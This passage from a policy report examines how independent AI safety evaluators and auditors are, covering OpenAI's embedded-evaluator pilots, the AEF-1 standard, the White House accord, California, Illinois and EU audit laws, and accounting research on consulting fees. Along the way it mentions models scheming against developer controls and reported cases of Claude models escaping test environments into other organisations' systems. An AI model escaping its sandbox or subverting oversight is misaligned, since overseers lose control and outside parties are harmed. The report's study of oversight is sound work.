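| Explaining the limits | Evaluators publish their access and terms | METR may say whether its findings depend on redacted material | Transluce may say whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list refused requests |

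Apollo Research has more people and more time. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) to examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. Under these terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

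This rule on employees has a legitimate purpose, because staff can be wrong or speak about projects they barely know, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the company. An engineer might mention over lunch that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If no record survived and OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could tell the public only that it had an unconfirmed matter it couldn't describe.

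Apollo and OpenAI have also worked together before, testing training methods that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. If OpenAI adopted changes based on that earlier work, Apollo would face a self-review threat, although the experience also explains why OpenAI would want Apollo for the job.

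Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent assessment. OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says the main objective is to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz comments that this looks a lot like contract work, and the certifiers' ban on advice would rule it out. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but OpenAI calls both Goodfire and Transluce embedded assessors, so a reader could mistake Goodfire's help for an independent assessment.

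Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed that it didn't meet Altman's pledge but welcomed it because it was voluntary and the partners were credible. OpenAI presented the pilots as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz found this plausible. Those commitments are easier to keep than Altman's pledge because the accord doesn't define independence.

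The pilots are also short. GovAI's researchers had recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. A developer that knows an evaluator will leave in six weeks can postpone a questionable decision until the evaluator has gone.

### The gaps in AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed criticism of the Forum's approach. His first post, on 28 November, examined who runs and funds the Forum's members. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard, and he published a critique of it on 3 December. In that critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that the 19-page document ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. By his count, about a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work.

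Recent employment is his clearest example. The checklist question is whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month could truthfully answer "no", and so could someone who had just finished a consulting contract with the developer or had a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

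Bak-Coleman found three cases in which an evaluator had ties to the company being evaluated. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR answered "no" for simultaneous employment on its checklist. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to GPT-4o's safety documentation, later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. A third person moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and METR's checklist for that report doesn't show the earlier job.

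He is right about the wording of the question, but he learned of the job talks from the disclosures that METR published with its assessment. METR had therefore told readers more than the specific question required, in line with the general duty in section 2.4. However, AEF-1 did not remove the person from the project. Readers know from the disclosure that one evaluator had something to gain from pleasing Anthropic, but they can't tell which judgements that person influenced.

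A rule against working on an evaluation while discussing a job with the developer would be a small burden. The evaluator would lose one person for one project, and that person could avoid exclusion by postponing the talks. A long ban on former employees would be a much greater burden in a field this small, so disclosure is probably the better rule for them. The GPT-4o case falls between the two. A waiting period like the one for certifiers, applied only to people who had worked on the safety of the model under evaluation, would affect very few evaluators.

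Section 2.2 also leaves a gap for competitors. It would let OpenAI control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, although point 3 of section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose any equity that OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman mentions Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025 and which now works inside OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire or even that it still holds the stake. Still, an investor in that position could gain from a harsh report on its rival, or from learning how the rival trains its models. For comparison, American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines may discuss a drug if they have ties to a competing drug's maker, but they may not vote on the affected recommendations.

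The Forum's own letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point. Its signatories wanted no embedded evaluator to be owned or governed by "frontier AI companies", a phrase that includes competitors. The Forum could close much of the gap by adding this wording to AEF-1. The wording would still allow a small shareholding, since that brings neither ownership nor control.

Among family members, AEF-1 seems to cover mainly spouses, equivalent partners and dependants. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before assessing it, while their father invests in the developer and also funds the evaluator through a charity. No specific question in the checklist would catch any of this, though adding siblings and parents would take only a few words. An honest evaluator would disclose these ties under the general duty, but specific questions exist largely for people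 who would not volunteer the information.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the prospect of future access. A longer checklist wouldn't help, because every evaluator that hopes to return has an interest in future access, and disclosing it would tell readers nothing about a specific evaluator. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating its next round of access while it writes its first report. The Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation, but a developer can always say that it chose a different evaluator for other reasons. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which evaluators return, a question that belongs with the evidence on payment and selection.

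His last objection is that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that refuses developers' money has to find funding elsewhere. A donor with a large holding in Anthropic could lose money if an evaluator it supports published a damaging report, and readers wouldn't know about the holding. An evaluator could ask its main donors about such holdings and publish the answers. Some donors might refuse to answer, which would also be useful to know.

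### Ties to effective altruism

Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), looked at the money and careers behind the Forum. Many of its members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has made AI safety one of its priorities. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help start evaluation groups, and staff move between all three kinds of organization.

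The head of Guidelight, one of these organisations, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded AIUC, the company that certifies and insures AI agents, and he signed the Forum's letter.

Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of AI developers, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying the evaluators. He expects defenders to answer that some donors have put their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He replies that he is criticising the structure, whatever the motives of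 the people in it.

The analogy is effective but incomplete. A charity funded by oil money would presumably want to play down the harm that oil does. Effective altruists fund AI safety work because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator who wanted to please them might exaggerate a danger. But the same donor can also have a financial reason to prefer a mild report. Which motive matters more will vary by donor, and Bak-Coleman's map of connections can't show which it is. He made the map with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report mistakes.

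He doesn't show that any of these ties changed a finding. But the specialists' case, like ISO's case for certification, depends on public trust, and a politician or developer who dislikes a report can use the ties to dismiss it. The Forum's recommendation that developers admit several evaluators would help more if those evaluators didn't share donors, advisers and former employers. A university laboratory or a government institute might disagree with METR for reasons that another group from the same circle wouldn't think of.

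### What developers want from assessors

Developers tend to see outside assessment as an addition to their own work. In its August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that third parties can complement internal safety processes but don't replace them. Developers decide when an assessment happens and how far it goes, based on what is most likely to produce useful results.

The report describes three functions for assessors. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work, for example by repeating a test in which a model fell just short of a danger threshold. In robustness testing, they choose their own methods, such as attacking the model's safeguards as a criminal might. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or extra staff.

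In supplementation, outsiders do the developer's work. Specialists who design a biology test for a developer in March shouldn't confirm in June that the test was sound. The report's account of the three functions doesn't rule out this overlap, and it allows developers to combine them. The report also lists both "actionable recommendations" and independence of judgement among the marks of an effective assessment. Recommendations specific enough to act on would look like consultancy to a certifier.

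The developers' report, from the Frontier Model Forum, also gives good reasons to grant evaluators the access they demand. The Forum admits that a reviewer who reads only documents sees how a system is meant to work but may miss how it performs under stress. It also says that repeating a test properly requires a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, which are often difficult to provide. However, it stresses the cost of replication and the need to protect trade secrets.

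OpenAI published its own expectations for safety assessors in September 2026. They consist of four priority areas and seven principles, one of which gives the developer time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly allow such a delay because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. The delay makes less sense for findings about a company's conduct. If a company ignored its own monitors for a month, publishing that fact would not help attackers, and delaying it would mainly give the company time to prepare its defence.

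OpenAI's rules for the November pilots also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment leaves out. A contract can therefore fill some of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found. But a developer that writes its own rule can change it for the next evaluator, and outsiders can't rely on different developers to use the same rule.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report publicly on each. It is easier to hold a company to a specific claim, such as "no model has tried to disable its monitor", than to a general statement that its safeguards are strong.

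Governments' technical institutes have concentrated on measurement methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. UK AISI, Britain's AI institute, expects that agreeing on methods will make different evaluations easier to compare.

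Comparable methods would also help with impartiality. The Frontier Model Forum had noted that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. An evaluator who is lenient with a developer can then attribute a surprising result to a difference in method. If two evaluators ran the same test under the same conditions, the lenient one would find it much harder to explain why its result differed. A shared method still wouldn't give either evaluator access to a developer's premises, which in 2026 remained largely up to the developer. The EU's AI Office has begun to take an interest in such access, asking experts in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for advice on embedded evaluations of the general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

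## The case for rules set by government

The certifiers' standard applies only to firms that want accreditation, accountants' codes apply only to accountants, and AEF-1 applies only to evaluators that adopt it. A developer that wants to avoid all three can hire someone who follows none of them. A legislature can prevent this by defining who counts as independent and applying that definition to everyone.

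A statute can also force a developer to open its files, fine it for refusing, and protect an auditor's employee who reports a sham audit, none of which a private body can do. Another argument for public rules is that the people who write private ones often profit from them. The AICPA's members sell the work that its independence code governs, and the evaluators behind AEF-1 decided how much of their own past to disclose. Legislators don't usually have such a business to protect, although they hear a great deal from people who do.

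### What the White House accord leaves to the companies

The White House accord of September 2026 involved the government but set no binding rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Each company should monitor its frontier models during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

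In response to recent accidents, the accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The accord created no regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord doesn't define independence, so officials would have no definition to apply if a signatory hired the consultancy that had designed its controls to audit those controls. Desai points out that the board committee also depends on the outside assessor, because directors can't deal properly with a risk that the assessor has played down.

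At a meeting on 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

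The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they might apply, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Even an auditor with no ties to a developer could then correctly report that the developer had met a very low standard.

The auditors' task has become less clear as well. Under the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is one of the controls that the auditor was supposed to assess. An auditor that monitored a developer's models and then assessed the developer's monitoring would be judging its own work. The statement may be loosely drafted, but a legal definition of the auditor's task would have removed the ambiguity.

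### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, defines independence in some detail. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a page in the newsroom's database of state legislation, has the final text, the earlier drafts and the legislature's analyses.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. It probably includes a review of whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework, because another California law requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. A test of how well a model writes malware probably falls outside the definition.

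A registered auditor must follow several rules on independence:

- It may not evaluate anything that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client.
- It may not assign a person to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- A person working on the audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client while taking part in it.
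- It may not do the audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee doesn't count as such a tie by itself.

The ban on evaluating one's own work is narrower than the certifiers' ban on consultancy, since a firm may advise one company and audit another. But it has no time limit, which avoids the main weakness of the certifiers' fixed waiting period. An auditor that wrote a client's procedure for approving new models can't assess that procedure while the client still uses it, even after two years.

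The Larkfield case shows gaps in the rules. Larkfield Advisory, a separate company in the same group as Larkfield Certification, wrote the X-ray firm's risk procedure. California's ban covers what "the auditor" designed and doesn't mention sister companies, so Larkfield Certification would have to consider only the general rule about ties that impair independence. The freelance auditor who had advised the X-ray firm until 18 months earlier could probably take part, because the 12-month rule applies to the client's former employees and doesn't mention its former consultants, and the 12 months have passed anyway.

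In a covered audit in California, a team member in job talks would have to stop the talks or leave the team. Disclosing the talks, as METR did at Anthropic, wouldn't be enough.

Registration involves much less scrutiny than accreditation. An auditor submits a description of itself, its procedures and the standards it uses, but no official observes its work before registering it. The agency may investigate when somebody complains, and it can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. The law therefore relies on someone noticing and reporting a problem. Employees are the most likely to know of violations, so the law bars auditors from silencing or punishing those who report them.

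The audit report must describe anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This would help readers of a heavily restricted evaluation, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the client, and doesn't require anyone to publish it.

### The accountants' exemption

Licensed accountants and their firms must register, but the law treats them as meeting the independence rules if they follow California's accountancy law and the AICPA's code and attestation standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

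A sensible reason for the exemption is that accountants already have an independence code and a regulator that can take away their licences, and a second set of rules could conflict with the first. But the AICPA's code can allow a firm to assess controls on which it has advised the client, whereas a specialist AI auditor that had materially designed the same controls would have to refuse the work. The exemption could therefore give accountancy firms a commercial advantage in the cases that worry supporters of a ban.

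The Senate added the exemption late, when it amended the bill on 25 August. CalMatters lists the Board of Accountancy among the organisations that opposed the bill, but the Senate's list of opponents, dated the same day as the amendments, doesn't include it. The Board may have dropped its objection because of the exemption, though its reasons aren't in the record.

### What the drafts lost and gained

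Earlier drafts of AB 1405 were stricter about money and jobs, and barred auditors from accepting employment with a client for 12 months after completing an audit. Under the final text, an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit is finished. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the client during the audit, even if the two don't discuss it until afterward.

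This rule may have been hard to keep because California generally disfavors restrictions on employment. The drafts had to override a state law that makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. A shorter ban, or one limited to the person who signed the report, might have been a workable compromise.

Two other rules were weaker in the final law. The drafts prohibited any financial interest in the client apart from the audit fee, but the law prohibits only interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. An auditor with a few shares in a developer could argue that they were too few to matter. A later draft barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version covers only people whose jobs involved the subject of the audit, which seems reasonable, since former employees in unrelated jobs, such as receptionists, pose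 little threat to an audit's independence.

The start date also moved from 2027 to 2029, and a clause against knowingly making material misrepresentations in a report was removed, though other laws against fraud presumably still apply.

Although the legislature relaxed the rules on self-interest, it tightened those on self-review. The final law explicitly bans evaluating one's own work, which the earlier drafts did not. It also covers voluntary audits of compliance, whereas the drafts applied only to audits that a statute required an independent third party to carry out.

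### Verification organisations under SB 813

SB 813, a companion law to AB 1405 enacted on the same day, creates a higher status for some auditors (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

Such an organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. It must manage its conflicts of interest, remain free of the company's control and have no "operational or management dependence" on it. Each year it must report any change in its governance or funding relevant to its independence. This partly answers Bak-Coleman's complaint about undisclosed donors, although the organisation may have to judge which changes are relevant.

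An earlier draft also ruled out financial dependence. The drafters may have dropped this condition because any auditor that takes a fee depends on its clients to some extent. They could have limited the share of income that may come from one client, but did not. An organisation that earned 80% of its income from one developer could therefore still apply, and the agency would have to decide whether the money affected the organisation's judgement.

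The first versions of the bill would have gone much further by having the Attorney General designate the organisations and write conflict-of-interest rules for them. They would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. A later draft reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption would have made certificates very valuable, giving developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

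Neither California law requires a developer to hire an auditor. According to the Assembly's analysis of AB 1405, California had proposed several audit requirements but enacted none. The state has regulated auditors before deciding who needs an audit.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois took the opposite approach, requiring audits but saying little about auditors. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed both chambers of the Illinois General Assembly in 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's central section. That section requires the company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on new models by the time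 it releases them.

Under the independence rules in section 10(d), the developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make any payment depend on the results. The auditor's report must list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

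Section 10(d) doesn't bar auditors who have advised the developer. A consultancy could write a developer's risk framework in 2027 and audit the developer's compliance with it in 2028. Someone could argue that such an audit wasn't "independent" or that accepted auditing standards forbade it, but the Act doesn't define independence or name the standards. It doesn't define "financial interest" either. The term usually refers to things like shares and loans, and a court might hesitate to include past consulting fees, since the Act lets the developer pay for the audit.

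The disclosure rule might not reveal the advice, because it covers the conflicts of "any personnel involved in the audit". If the consultants who wrote the framework took no part in the audit, the firm could truthfully say that its audit team had no conflicts. A careful auditor would mention the earlier contract when describing how it manages conflicts, but a firm could also describe its procedures in general terms without mentioning it.

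The Act is stricter about ownership. If Anthropic still held its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic. But it could audit OpenAI, because the rule covers only the developer under audit, not its competitors.

In Illinois, the auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and forbid it to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Each redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, whereas METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information.

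The state itself may not see the whole report. The Act gives the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General access "with redactions", although another clause implies that they may hold unredacted copies. If officials can read only what the developer leaves unredacted, they will find it hard to tell whether the auditor was thorough.

A developer that doesn't get an independent audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor.

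### Stricter independence rules in the EU

European law comes closest to making the certifiers' ban a public rule. Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems need an assessment by a notified body, a firm that a national authority has approved for this work. These include certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves.

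Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The rule on competitors fills a gap in AEF-1 and the Illinois Act. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything, particularly consultancy, that could conflict with their independent judgement.

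Frontier models fall under a different part of the AI Act. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Those experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the one whose model is being evaluated. The developer doesn't choose them, and the Commission can fine it for refusing access to the model.

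This is the strictest definition of independence in any of these laws, and it could be hard to apply. The Commission might lose most of the specialists it needs if "independent" excluded everyone with a recent tie to a developer, but excluding only current employees would make the rule weaker than its wording suggests.

The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, takes a more moderate approach. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not do these audits for the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

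The ban on later sales addresses a motive that the American laws mostly don't cover. An auditor that hopes to win a consulting contract from a client has a reason to go easy on it, even if it has never advised that client before. A legislature could apply the same rule to frontier developers while still letting firms advise other companies.

| Text | Is the assessment compulsory? | Earlier advice to the client | Money | Jobs and time limits |
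|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No | No audit of one's own material work | No interest likely to impair independence | 12 months for former staff in relevant jobs; no job talks during the audit |
| California SB 813 | No | No specific rule | Market-rate fees, not tied to the result | None specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No specific rule | No financial interest either way; fees not tied to the result | None specified; staff conflicts disclosed |
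| White House accord | Promised, but voluntary | No rule | No rule | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | For some high-risk systems | No consultancy that could conflict with independent judgement | Independent of the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest | None specified |
| EU AI Act, appointed experts | If the Commission decides to evaluate | Independent of all AI providers | Independent of all AI providers | None specified |
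| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes, yearly for the largest platforms | No related services for 12 months before or after | Fees not tied to the result | At most ten consecutive years |

### Auditors who suggest improvements

Both American states expect auditors to help fix the problems they find. In California, the audit report must describe, "if appropriate", the technical, operational or governance measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. In Illinois, the report must include any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act also requires operational recommendations when the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive. ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, forbids certifiers from recommending specific solutions.

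Lawmakers have a good reason to want this advice. A weak safeguard on a frontier model could harm people who have no contract with the developer, and those people benefit if an expert who understands the weakness explains how to repair it. Finding a consultant is less urgent for a factory with a poor filing system.

Suppose an auditor in Illinois recommends in 2028 that a developer hold back any model that scores above a certain level on a biology test, and the developer agrees. If the same auditor examines in 2029 whether the policy works, it will be assessing its own idea. Neither Illinois nor California requires the developer to change auditors. California's ban might apply if the auditor had "materially designed" the safeguard, but describing a measure in a legally required report probably doesn't count as materially designing it.

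A firm that offers both ISO/IEC 42001 certification and Californian audits could face conflicting demands. Recommending a specific monitoring tool to a certification client could breach ISO/IEC 42006, but a Californian regulator might find a report unhelpful if it said only that monitoring was inadequate. The words "if appropriate" give the firm some room. It could describe what a good control should achieve and let the client choose the tool. Regulators could also let the auditor recommend freely but require another firm to check the repair.

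### Are the standards too immature?

Industry groups opposed AB 1405 partly because they thought AI auditing wasn't ready. In the Senate's analysis of the bill, the Business Software Alliance called the existing system "immature" and said it lacked comprehensive audit standards, a strong framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources. The group preferred impact assessments, and argued that a general framework might commit the state to audits before the legislature had worked out which problems they were meant to solve.

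The legislature's analysts replied that accountability had to develop alongside the technology. They wanted a system for identifying reliable auditors in place before any law required audits. They also quoted a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. The report acknowledged that much work remained on standards and advised auditors, in the meantime, to show how they had reached their conclusions so that others could check them. Anthropic supported the bill as a simple but important step towards a supply of qualified auditors.

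The objection is much stronger for technical methods than for independence. A government can forbid a firm from auditing its own work before a mature test for deceptive behaviour exists. AB 1405 supplies part of the framework for professional conduct that the Alliance said was missing. Impact assessments wouldn't fill that gap, because a company can write its own.

The complaint about standards is harder to answer. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few are available for frontier models, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer. This is a bigger concern for Illinois than for California, because audits become compulsory in Illinois in 2028.

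Some of the evidence for mandatory audits is also weak. The Assembly's analysis cited a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 91% of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. KPMG sells such audits, and the leaders' opinions don't show that audits work.

Public rules also have drawbacks. The Government Operations Agency expected AB 1405 to cost it between $5 million and $10 million a year. Amending a statute can also take years, while a private standard-setter can make a small change, such as adding siblings to a disclosure form, in an afternoon. California tried to reduce this delay by letting the agency adopt further professional standards without a new law.

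### An auditor of auditors

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed that policymakers combine private expertise with public authority by creating a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". It would be modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Miles Brundage of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, led the work, with co-authors from universities, evaluation groups and companies.

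The new body would write standards, which would take effect only after the government approved them. It could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. Because it would sit outside the civil service, its designers hope it could keep pace with the private sector. The PCAOB works similarly. Congress created it as a nonprofit under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules.

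The evaluation field would run an accreditation programme alongside it, with several tiers and specialist endorsements. A small laboratory might qualify to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon but not to review a developer's governance. This would ease the shortage of qualified assessors because no firm would need every skill. The paper also suggests that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

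To keep auditors independent, the proposal would also require them to disclose their financial relationships, and would impose a waiting period on people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Standard terms of engagement would keep developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. If every auditor had the same rights of access and publication, a developer couldn't choose one that accepted a veto over its report.

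Inspection would add a way to find poor audits without waiting for a complaint, which the state laws lack. California's agency can investigate a complaint, but an outsider who reads a tidy report may see nothing to complain about. An inspector could choose an audit at random, read the working papers and ask why the auditor had spent one hour on a safeguard that needed three days. To inspect a frontier developer's auditor, the inspector would need access to secrets about unreleased models, which developers would probably resist giving to yet another organisation.

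A new inspectorate would also have trouble finding staff. It would need people who understood frontier models well enough to challenge an evaluator's judgement, and most of them already work for developers or evaluators. Requiring a long wait between leaving those jobs and becoming an inspector would make recruitment harder, while a short wait would let people inspect their recent colleagues. The PCAOB could at least recruit from a large profession that had used accounting standards for decades.

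Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that the new system would affect, including METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the insurer AIUC. Their experience makes the proposal better informed, but they may prefer standards that their own employers can meet. Final approval by the government offers some protection if officials have enough expertise to reject a weak standard. The paper also suggests that AI companies, among others, fund early research into audit quality, which means audited firms would help pay for assessing their own auditors.

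An American body with this kind of authority would probably need an act of Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. Under Illinois's Act, a developer may follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's requirements, but only if the federal document requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. The White House accord would be unlikely to qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

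## Does advising a client distort a later audit?

Supporters of the certifiers' ban believe advice corrupts a later audit, while supporters of the accountancy model think a careful firm can usually prevent this. Accounting researchers have studied the question for decades, because audit firms have long sold consulting to their audit clients and several countries make companies disclose how much they pay for each service.

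Advice could bias an audit through both the self-review threat and the self-interest threat. Consulting fees are especially tempting because consulting tends to be more profitable than auditing, according to *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023). The paper describes a 1981 model by the economist DeAngelo, in which auditors charge less than cost for a first audit and recover the loss in later years. A client can then pressure its auditor by threatening to leave, and the threat is stronger if consulting has made the later audits cheaper to do.

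The rival hypothesis is that advising a client improves a later audit. Someone who has installed a company's accounting software knows where errors are likely to be, and an auditor from another firm might never look there.

Advising a client could make an auditor both better at finding faults and less willing to report them. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both discover a serious misstatement and report it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor with no other ties to the client has a 60% chance of finding a certain fault and a 90% chance of reporting it once found. The auditor would then report the fault 54% of the time. If advising the client raised the first figure to 80% and lowered the second to 70%, the auditor would report it 56% of the time. A researcher who saw only these results would conclude that advising made no difference, even though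 it had made the auditor much less willing to report bad news. An independent auditor who got the same knowledge another way, such as through longer access to the client's staff, would still report 90% of the faults found, and so would report this one 72% of the time.

### What the fees show

American companies had to start disclosing their auditors' fees in February 2001. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first months of disclosures, from 3,074 companies outside the financial sector. More than 95% of the companies had bought non-audit services from their auditors, and those services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

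One study looked for earnings management, which means adjusting reported profit, often within the accounting rules, to make it look better or smoother. Companies that paid high non-audit fees were more likely to match analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them by one cent a share, and less likely to fall just short. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that moving from the lowest quarter of companies to the highest, ranked by the share of fees spent on non-audit services, raised a typical company's chance of matching or just beating forecasts by 8%. Companies with high non-audit fees also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of the gap between profit and cash flow that a statistical model can't explain. But the fees had no relationship with another sign of earnings management, a slight rise in profit over the previous year.

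In the same year, *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) reported the opposite result with a different measure. The researchers examined going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Clients dislike these warnings because they can frighten off lenders, so an auditor who had lost independence should give fewer of them. The researchers found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation outweighed the benefits of pleasing a client.

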